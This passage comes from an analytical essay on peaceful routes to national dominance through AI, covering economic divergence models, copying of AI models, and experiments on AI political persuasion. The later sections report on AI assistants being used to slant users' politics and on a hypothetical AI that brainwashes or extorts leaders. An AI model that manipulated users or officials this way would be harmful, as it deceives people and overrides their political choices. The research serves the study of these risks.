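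No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Forethought replies that a leader could withstand the disruption. If a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also use the threat of a break to negotiate a trade deal that protected its lead, or it could reduce its dependence gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell. If economies were doubling every year, it would soon make up the lost growth.

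The reply depends on a break hurting both sides equally, but it might not. If the leader's output fell by two-thirds, from 60 to 20, and the others' fell by half, from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its majority. A country that leads in AI could be especially exposed, because its main strength is in thinking, while most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are in other countries.

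Davidson himself makes a similar point. American AI systems would be most profitable if they told workers in, say, Germany how to turn their existing factories into robot plants. The robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation of robots there. American companies might collect most of the profit, but only if they didn't have to compete with each other. The German government could tax the factories either way. So a country with a big lead in AI might still not have most of the world's production.

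### Copying and the leader's own politics

The objection that troubles Forethought most is that other countries could copy the leader. How quickly they could do so after AGI is a separate question from whether the leader would try to stop them. Davidson doubts that the United States would try as things stand. It would lose sales, and cutting off other democracies to become dominant would offend many Americans, though cutting off only authoritarian countries might offend fewer. But he thinks it might try if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy.

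### The precedent

If 51 of 100 people who each control 1% of the economy form a trading bloc and exclude the other 49, the bloc will eventually produce nearly everything. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc, and countries might reason the same way.

Forethought gives four reasons why potential members might join the bloc anyway. They might accept the risk of a later split, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group within the bloc could use as a reason to break away. AI might let them make binding promises not to split. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop half of its own economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the ideology and government arguments the most convincing.

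The argument from government doesn't help the bloc that already has a majority, since that bloc is an alliance. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and the alliance somewhat more than half, so the United States makes up nearly half of the alliance. Once the alliance had outgrown everyone else, the United States would need only one or two partners to outgrow the rest of its allies. The allies would have to trust it not to do this. They might well, since many already rely on it for their defence, but they would have good reason to ask for guarantees and to keep some trade with countries outside the alliance.

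### Sunlight and other unclaimed resources

A country could also get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. The largest by far is sunlight in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought suggests that a country able to collect the rest could increase its output about a billionfold, if it didn't run out of raw materials.

A temporary lead in technology could become a permanent lead in resources. Suppose the leader reached 90% of world output through faster growth. Sooner or later it would run out of technologies to discover, its growth would slow, and the others would catch up. But if it had taken 90% of the solar system's resources by then, the others could match its technology and still have only a tenth of the resources.

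It is less clear that space could create a dominant country in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if the others realised what was at stake and hurried to claim a share. The leader would do better if the first to arrive could take nearly everything, for instance by using the first machines in space to build many more before anyone else got there. Davidson finds this plausible but doesn't try to settle it.

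The other economies might have some time to respond. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Energy use could therefore double about twelve times before it matched that rate. This would take about twelve years if energy use doubled every year, but only a few months if it doubled every week or two.

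The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, China and Russia, might also constrain the leader. Article I leaves all states free to explore and use space. Article II prohibits "national appropriation" of space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Neither article mentions the Sun's energy. Putting solar collectors into orbit around the Sun looks lawful, because a state would be using space without claiming territory. But if its collectors left no room for anyone else's, other states could fairly argue that it had appropriated space by using it.

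Lawyers already have a similar dispute about mining. A 2015 US law lets US citizens own what they extract from asteroids, and critics say this conflicts with the treaty. The treaty would probably do more to justify other states' objections than to stop a determined leader, because it has no body to enforce its rules and any party can withdraw on a year's notice. Still, Forethought presents economic growth as a way to dominate without breaking international norms, and taking most of the solar system would be hard to describe that way.

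### A single company

Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, and considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI. It might get one by automating AI research first, and protect it by buying most of the world's AI chips or lobbying for favourable regulation. It would then have nearly all the world's cognitive labour, but would still need factories, robots and other physical capital.

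Forethought puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. Suppose a company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a competitor caught up. If its machines doubled in number every month, it would have $512 trillion at the end (1 × 2⁹), more than everyone else combined. But Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI. At that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. He has since become more optimistic about the speed, because by that stage the company would probably have AI well beyond AGI.

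A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its competitors. Its greatest obstacle would be its own government, which could tax it, break it up or take it over, and would have strong security reasons to do so.

### The United States after 1945

Even if one country produced most of the world's output, it would not necessarily control the others. The United States did not control the Soviet Union after the Second World War, although it was much richer and for four years was the only country with nuclear weapons. By Maddison's figures, the United States produced 27% of world output in 1950 and the Soviet Union just under 10%. He gives no figure for 1945, when war damage elsewhere had probably made the American share even larger. Together with Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the United States had about 60% of world output in 1950, more than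 the majority Davidson's argument requires.

This wealth gave the United States a great deal of influence over its friends. The United States paid for much of Western Europe's recovery and did more than any other country to design the postwar monetary system. It had far less success with the Soviet Union. Between 1945 and its first atomic test in 1949, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, and blockaded West Berlin. Stalin also turned down American aid under the Marshall Plan and made his Eastern European allies do the same.

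The American-led group did not outgrow its rival over the next 25 years either. In 1973 it still had about 59% of world output and the Soviet Union still had more than 9%, as would happen if both grew exponentially at the same rate. The Soviet economy later fell behind, and by 1998 the countries of the former Soviet Union had only about 3% of world output. Economic weakness probably helped bring the Soviet Union down, so a patient rival can gain a lot from being richer. But Russia kept its nuclear weapons and later pursued a foreign policy that the United States strongly opposed.

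The comparison has limits. The Soviet Union had about a third of America's output, enough to maintain a huge army and build a nuclear arsenal. A state with 1% of the leader's output might not be able to keep up at all. The United States might also have got much more by threatening nuclear war, but that would not have been a peaceful route.

### Would growth be decisive on its own?

Outgrowing every other economy would probably not give a country a decisive advantage over a large rival with nuclear weapons. The country would have to prevail on matters that its rival considers vital, and economic growth gives it no obvious way to do so. It could offer very attractive trade or threaten to withhold it, but a rival that can feed and defend itself may refuse, as Stalin did. Small countries and those that depend on imports would find it much harder to refuse.

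The leader might be able to make its position permanent, but a lot would have to go right. Machines would have to take over nearly all essential tasks, including physical ones. A country or alliance with well over half of world output would have to hold together and prevent copying for long enough. It would probably also have to secure most of the resources in space before its growth slowed. Forethought makes each of these steps sound possible, but no country has managed the equivalent of all of them. Economists who stress bottlenecks doubt that even the first step will happen soon.

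Growth meets the condition that the advantage be won without force or the threat of force, as long as the leader only gets richer. But the most obvious way to turn 90% of the world's output into control over a stubborn rival is to buy weapons the rival can't match, and a concession won that way would not meet the condition.

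## Whether an AI lead compounds or fades

Technological leads have usually faded, as Britain's did after the Industrial Revolution and America's did in semiconductors. A lead in AI could fade too, or it could help its holder pull further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report by a RAND economist, is the most detailed attempt to tell these cases apart.

Sytsma says a country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself so strongly that rivals can't restore the balance in time, whatever policies they try. This is a weaker claim than decisive strategic advantage because it covers only resources. Sytsma takes no position on whether such a country could get its way politically or militarily.

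### How RAND's model works

Sytsma models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- Technology: how good each bloc's AI and other production methods are.
- Deployment: how much of the economy's work AI does.
- Hardware: the chips, data centres and electricity available to run AI.
- Capital: all other machines and buildings.

Better technology makes AI worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology. Both raise the leader's income. The leader spends some of that income on hardware, which allows still wider use, and on other capital, which raises income again. Meanwhile the follower copies, hires and invests, which tends to close the gaps. The outcome depends mainly on six parameters:

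| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Yearly rate at which the technology gap grows (if positive) or closes (if negative) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much a lead in deployment adds to the lead in technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much a lead in technology adds to the lead in deployment | 0 to 1 |
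| μ | How much a lead in income adds to the lead in hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |

If λx is −0.14, for example, half of a technology gap disappears in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI speeds up AI research more than copying can offset. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, and in the model the lead then grows whatever the other parameters are.

A lead can also compound without an intelligence explosion, through use. As long as hardware is plentiful, this happens if

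βρ > λx·λz

The left side measures how strongly use and improvement reinforce each other, and the right side measures the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. Suppose λx is −0.14 and λz is −0.17, so their product is about 0.024. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows. In that case, a 10% lead in deployment adds about 2 percentage points a year to the lead in technology, and a 10% lead in technology adds the same to the lead in deployment. Even then, the lead would take about 15 years to double.

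When hardware is scarce, extra demand for AI can't turn into extra use until somebody builds more data centres. The lead then compounds if the leader reinvests enough of its income, which with quickly adjusting capital means

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The left side combines learning from use with reinvestment in hardware, and the right side combines the fading of the technology lead with the fading of the hardware lead, after allowing for reinvestment. If λx is −0.14 and λh is −0.20, no value of β in Sytsma's range is high enough to satisfy the inequality unless μ is above about 0.025. By his conversion, the leader would have to invest roughly an extra 2.5% of its output in AI hardware every year. He estimates world spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 at about $410 billion a year, or 0.4% of world output. The leading country's share would be higher, but this loop probably needs a much bigger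 building programme than the world had then.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing parameters at random from their ranges. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Capital adjusted quickly to income in half the runs and slowly in the rest.

The blocs converged in about 20% of runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of capital, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's by year 20. If the two had started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open that gap in 20 years. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

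A longer head start made large gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged. Slow capital mostly delayed the divergence. The remaining runs were technically diverging, but their leaders were on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. These runs took a median of about 10 years to reach the gap, and some took only three, according to a short essay about the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Only 82 runs reached the gap without an explosion. They took about 14.5 years, and the hardware loop drove 80 of them.

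The deployment loop drove only two because hardware runs short as deployment grows, and the lead can then keep growing only if it meets the stricter condition for the hardware loop. Weak learning from use isn't the reason, since under the ranges in the table, about 86% of draws without an intelligence explosion satisfy the deployment loop's condition.

### Acting late

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's AI progress and restricts its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for instance through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented:

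| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped. In runs with an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about 25% of hundredfold gaps if the follower began while the income gap was still small. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response may matter more than its strength. This conclusion fits the runs with an explosion better than the runs without one, in which strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial even at a fivefold gap.

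The 11.5% figure partly reflects how mild even "strong" denial is. It lowers λx by only 0.06, while λx ranges up to 0.50, and only about one positive draw in eight is below 0.06. A measure that did more to stop AI from speeding up AI research would presumably work better. The 92.8% figure is based on only about 80 runs.

It is also unclear how a follower would carry out either kind of denial. A no-attack commitment would prevent it from sabotaging the leader's data centres. The follower would have to withhold something the leader needed, and it might have nothing suitable.

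### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62% of draws assume an intelligence explosion from the start. All of those runs diverge, so the share that converges could not have been much above 38%, whatever the other parameters were. The results therefore do not imply a 50% chance of economic dominance.

About 2,500 runs had an intelligence explosion, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion, only about 5% reached that gap, and more than half converged. The model therefore mostly shows that a lead becomes enormous if AI progress is self-reinforcing for the leader alone, but it can't show how likely that is.

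The top of the range for λx is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast. He assumes that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, so the technology gap would widen by about 0.53 a year. But the model multiplies λx by the size of the gap, so the widening keeps accelerating. The two approaches agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's, and beyond that point the model probably exaggerates the widening. Sytsma says there is no evidence about the values of β and ρ, so he uses the whole range from 0 to 1 for both.

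The income gap is per person, so the relative size of the two economies also depends on population. China has about four times as many people as the United States. If America had a hundredfold lead in income per person, its economy would be about 25 times the size of China's. If China had the same lead, its economy would be about 400 times the size of America's.

Sytsma lists many other simplifications. The most important are these:

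- AI can do any job that a person can do. If people remain necessary for some work, extra AI adds less to output and the loops are weaker, at least until AI does most of the work. Sytsma finds that this changes the timing and size of a lead but doesn't rule out a decisive one. Economists who expect bottlenecks would put more weight on it.
- The blocs don't trade goods or services. Trade could help a follower learn, or it could leave the follower content to buy the leader's AI and never build its own.
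- The parameters never change. Sytsma accepts that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap would stop growing at some point, though it could still be very large.
- No third countries, alliances or government responses appear, apart from the two tested policies.
- AI systems work reliably and remain under their owners' control.

### How far behind the followers are

The best current evidence on copying comes from open-weight AI models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with enough computers can run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far each one lags by finding when a proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among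 earlier open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, so the lag shows no obvious trend.

Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of research, gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in hacking. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, so the public tests may understate the lag.

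Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. But a lag of several months can mean only a small difference in test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' best models, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index.

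All these figures compare publicly available models. Companies have stronger models they haven't released, so the real lead could be longer.

Whether the lag is growing depends on the measure. Epoch AI's average rose by a month between late 2025 and May 2026. In hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the lag had shrunk from between six and ten months to between four and seven, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that the length of task an AI can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would mean open models are catching up. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so it has an interest in that result.

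The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays steady, as Kokotajlo's correction implies. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months, so closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. If progress sped up until task lengths doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. None of the recent figures looks like the start of runaway divergence, but they also don't show the gap steadily closing, as it eventually would in Sytsma's converging runs. The leaders may be discovering techniques about as fast as the followers copy them.

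### Copying AI, and trying to stop it

A company can improve its model by training it on the outputs of a better one, a method known as distillation. Forethought points out that any leader that sells access to its AI makes this possible. Even an announcement can help competitors. When OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more computation per question, which made similar systems much easier to build. Other countries can also take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

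Distillation may copy some capabilities better than others. Kimi K3 set a record for open-weight models in hacking tests by the British and American governments, but it was far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies another hard-to-copy advantage: closed laboratories could train their models directly on feedback from their own users. This would be the deployment loop in practice, and it would make β higher than copying alone suggests.

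American export controls on AI chips have not kept Chinese laboratories far behind in capability. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released the following January, scores 148. By Epoch's rough estimates, Moonshot used less than a tenth as much computing to train Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. A follower can benefit from better methods discovered in the meantime, so it doesn't need as much computing as the leader used.

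Chip controls could still limit how widely a country uses AI more than they limit how good its models are. A country with an excellent model but too few chips can't run it for every office and factory. According to the short essay on RAND's report, a more efficient model may close the gap in capability while leaving the gap in infrastructure as wide as before.

### From better models to a bigger economy

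Businesses have adopted AI much more slowly than laboratories have improved it. A quarter of American businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

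If they are right, ρ is low for now, because a better model doesn't quickly lead to wider use. This gives followers time to copy each advance before it affects the leader's output. It also supports Anthropic's point that wider use could make up for weaker models. According to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index, the United States leads in models and private investment, but China leads in robots. China's lead may matter more if the next stage of growth depends on physical work.

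Davidson's argument about foreign factories is another reason to expect copying after AGI. Most of the workers, machines and raw materials that AI could direct are outside whichever country leads, so most of the new machines would be built and improved abroad. If the American government banned its companies from selling AI services abroad, the companies might lose those customers to Chinese competitors.

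Sytsma's model can't capture this process, because it has no trade. The process could widen or narrow the lead. If German factories ran on American AI, Germany would gain robots and practical knowledge, while the American company might gain data that improved its models. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could eventually buy up most of the world's factories, or tell their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy new technologies.

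### Signs that a lead is compounding

Sytsma recommends watching the strength of the feedback loops, since by the time national incomes have clearly diverged it may be too late to respond. Several observations together would be good evidence that the world had entered the diverging regime:

- The gap in capability widens over several generations of models, even though followers can still study the leader's products and published methods. A longer lag in months at a time of faster progress would be especially strong evidence.
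- Models with many users improve faster than models with similar research budgets and fewer users. This would point to a high β.
- Each improvement in AI spreads through the leader's economy faster than through its rivals', so that the gap in use grows too. This would point to a high ρ.
- The leader's income from AI pays for a growing share of the world's computing power. A building boom that depended on investors' hopes would be weaker evidence, because the hardware loop has to be able to pay for itself.
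- The leader's technology gap grows faster as its AI takes over more of its research, and rivals with similar tools don't speed up as much. This would be the clearest sign of a positive λx, but outsiders could miss it if the leader kept its best models to itself.

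## How far AI persuasion could bend another country's politics

A leading state could also try to change what its rival wants. If the rival's voters or leaders came round to the leader's position, the leader would not need to outproduce anyone. AI could help in three ways:

- Mass persuasion moves many voters a little. To be decisive, it would have to bring in governments that gave way on vital matters, and later governments would have to be unable to reverse what they did.
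- Persuasion of leaders moves a few people a lot. Those people would have to make the concession and carry their colleagues and armed forces with them.
- Everyday AI assistants shape what people learn. The slant would have to be strong enough to change national policy, and users would have to miss it or put up with it for years.

Democracies are more exposed to mass persuasion than autocracies. Chinese citizens don't elect their national government, and the main American chatbots are not available in China. If the United States led in AI persuasion, it would therefore have to rely mainly on influencing China's leaders or stirring up popular unrest. China could use a similar lead to sway American elections as well.

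### What the experiments found

Most of the evidence is about mass persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by about 12 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up on an earlier version of GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

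Models persuaded best when they supplied a lot of information. Telling them to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring. It found no clear gain from conversation either, whereas in Hackenburg's experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

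A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Training aimed at persuasion could do more. The researchers built a second model to predict which of a small open model's possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among them. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as the effect of GPT-4o's August 2024 version. So a state that is well behind in AI might still be able to persuade people almost as well as the leading states.

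Making the models more persuasive also made them somewhat less accurate. Fact-checking found that 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 16 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. False claims are also a liability for a foreign government, since journalists and opponents can expose them.

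In a *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was at least 10 points. People probably hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about an unfamiliar ballot measure. If so, a foreign power might find it easier to change opinion on a technical trade rule than on national territory.

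Newer models are more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found two earlier Claude models about as persuasive as campaign adverts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than the adverts. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents rose by 20 percentage points after chats and by 13.5 after a video. The chats also took longer than the video, which lasted a minute at most.

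*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with skilled people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, all competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI moved opinion by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

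AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It answered almost at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders.

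Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. A foreign power might therefore find AI useful for turning out existing supporters, though voting or joining a protest takes more effort than signing a petition.

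Nearly all of this research measures the effect of one conversation. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that a single chat reduced polarisation only briefly, and suggested that lasting change may need repeated contact. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of many conversations add up or level off.

### From a paid experiment to a contested campaign

Experimenters pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to attract them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to attract people with adverts on Meta's platforms. One advert offering a dollar for a chat reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers estimate that if an advert reached 130 million American adults and the same share of people responded, it would lead to 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 extra votes.

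That estimate assumes that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment. The researchers asked 12 experts how well video adverts would work in real life, and the median answer was that the effect would be about 14% as large as in the experiment. If the chatbot's effect shrank by the same proportion, the estimate would fall from 57,000 votes to about 8,000. A rich state could easily afford the estimated $48 to $74 a vote, so the main constraint is people's attention, which the other side would also be competing for in a contested campaign.

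Russia's social media posts during the 2016 American election may have reached a large audience, but they had little apparent effect. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) matched survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts in their feeds. It estimates that Russian posts potentially reached at least 32 million American users. But 1% of the people surveyed accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who mostly supported Trump already, saw the most. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The study found no meaningful relationship between seeing Russian posts and changes in attitudes or votes. Modern AI might do better with the people it reached,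 because it could hold personal conversations with them instead of just showing them posts.

Other kinds of interference have worked better. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 American and Soviet or Russian interventions in foreign elections between 1946 and 2000. He estimated that they raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percentage points on average, and that open interventions worked better than secret ones. The methods included campaign money, promises of aid and threats to withdraw it, so persuasion accounts for only part of the effect.

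Influence operations already use AI, but there is no sign of a comparable effect. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used its Claude models to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Counts of accounts and replies don't measure how many people changed their minds. Covert operations now reportedly also use AI to converse with members of the public, which is closer to what works in experiments.

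### What a few points could do to an election

A rough formula gives the effect of persuasion on an election:

votes moved = effect on each person reached × share of voters reached × share of the effect left on polling day

Suppose a conversation moves people by 3 points, the top of the range in the Harris–Trump experiment, and a third of that remains after a month. Suppose also that each point means one voter in a hundred switches candidates. Each switch changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, because one loses a vote and the other gains it.

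| Who is reached, and when | Share of voters reached | Share of effect left | Votes moved | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who respond to an advert, a month before | 0.9% | one third | 0.01% | 0.02 points |
| Audience of a very large campaign, a month before | 10% | one third | 0.1% | 0.2 points |
| Users of a popular assistant, a month before | 50% | one third | 0.5% | 1 point |
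| Users of a popular assistant, on the eve of the vote | 50% | all | 1.5% | 3 points |

Joe Biden won Georgia by 0.2 points in 2020, Donald Trump won Pennsylvania by 1.7 in 2024, and Poland's 2025 presidential election was decided by 1.8. Advertising to draw voters into conversations with an AI could not have changed any of these results, but control of a popular assistant just before polling day could have changed them all. Overturning a 10-point gap would require the assistant to move its users by 10 points, more than three times the effect assumed here.

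These figures are high estimates of the persuader's effect because they exclude the other side's response and count the experimental effect in full. If only 14% of that effect carries over, which is the experts' figure, the 3 points in the last row become 0.4. Even changing the result might gain the foreign power little if both main parties oppose the concession it wants.

### Leaders and everyday assistants

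There is very little evidence about persuading national leaders. In the comparison with human experts, AI's advantage was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less), and leaders usually know a lot about their country's vital interests. Leaders also have advisers with different views, and colleagues who would be suspicious of a leader who suddenly adopted a rival's position. An autocracy may be more vulnerable to this kind of persuasion than a democracy, because fewer people need to agree before policy changes.

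Everyday assistants would give a persuasion campaign enough reach, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could influence public debates by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who gained control of the AI agents people rely on for political information could run a mass campaign through them.

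Such a campaign would be hard to hide for long, because anyone can question an assistant and publish the answers. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased, so exposure would weaken the campaign. A subtle slant in which facts an assistant mentions would be harder to detect, but it might also change fewer minds. If users noticed the slant, their response would depend on whether they could switch to another assistant, which in turn would depend on how much their country relied on foreign AI services.

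### Persuasion far beyond human skill

An AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would be decisive. Nuclear weapons deter nobody if the leader who controls them does not want to use them. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon considers an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders or the people in charge of its nuclear weapons. He is "not sure what could be done in that case", and adds that nuclear weapons might not even be among the five biggest problems. This concession matters because his case against AI dominance otherwise relies on nuclear deterrence.

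No experiment has come close to showing that AI can persuade people well enough to bend another country's politics. AI beats the best human persuaders by a few points, apparently because it can write more in the time available, an advantage limited by how fast people can read. If persuasiveness kept rising with computing power at the rate found in the 2025 British experiments, a millionfold increase in computing power would add less than 10 points. Better training could matter more than computing power, so this doesn't prove that there is a ceiling. Short text chats with strangers are also a poor test of an AI that spends months getting to know one official.

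Targets can also defend themselves. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that chatbots can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved the change in opinion without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. Warning people about a chatbot's purpose may matter more than telling them it is an AI, because Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or as a human.

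A state could also use its own AI to check a rival's claims and argue the other side. This would help because people are bad at spotting false claims themselves. In the comparison with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely affected whether participants thought their partner had lied. The defender's AI might not need to be as capable as the attacker's, given how much training improved a small open model. But the state would have to recognise the threat in time, and leaders already won over by a foreign AI would be unlikely to order this defence.

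### Division without control

Fearon expects AI propaganda to divide societies through "mass subversion", in which individuals, small groups and states use AI to run influence campaigns that spread distrust. He thinks social media has already done some of this damage and AI would make it worse. People who trust nobody find it harder to act together, including in response to AI. He doubts that agreements between governments could do much to limit such campaigns.

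Political division in a rival country could help a leader that was already pulling ahead by another route. A rival with a paralysed legislature might fail to fund its own AI industry or to agree on trade restrictions in time. But paralysis doesn't give the leader control, and it can prevent concessions, because a government that can't pass a budget may also be unable to ratify a treaty. The leader's own society would be vulnerable to the same kind of campaign from rivals or its own citizens.

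### Would persuasion be decisive on its own?

Persuasion needs no force, so it meets that condition for a decisive peaceful route more easily than economic growth does. Current evidence gives little reason to think it would meet the other two. A shift of a few points can decide a close election, but that is far from making a major power surrender its territory or its means of defence. The effects of persuasion also fade within months, and voters can remove a government they come to regret.

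The fading would matter less if a government made an irreversible concession while in office. For instance, it might dismantle its nuclear weapons, which its successors could find very hard to rebuild. Mass persuasion could then be decisive, but only if the election was close, the winner was willing to make the concession, and the country's other institutions allowed it. An AI that could reliably control leaders would not depend on these conditions.

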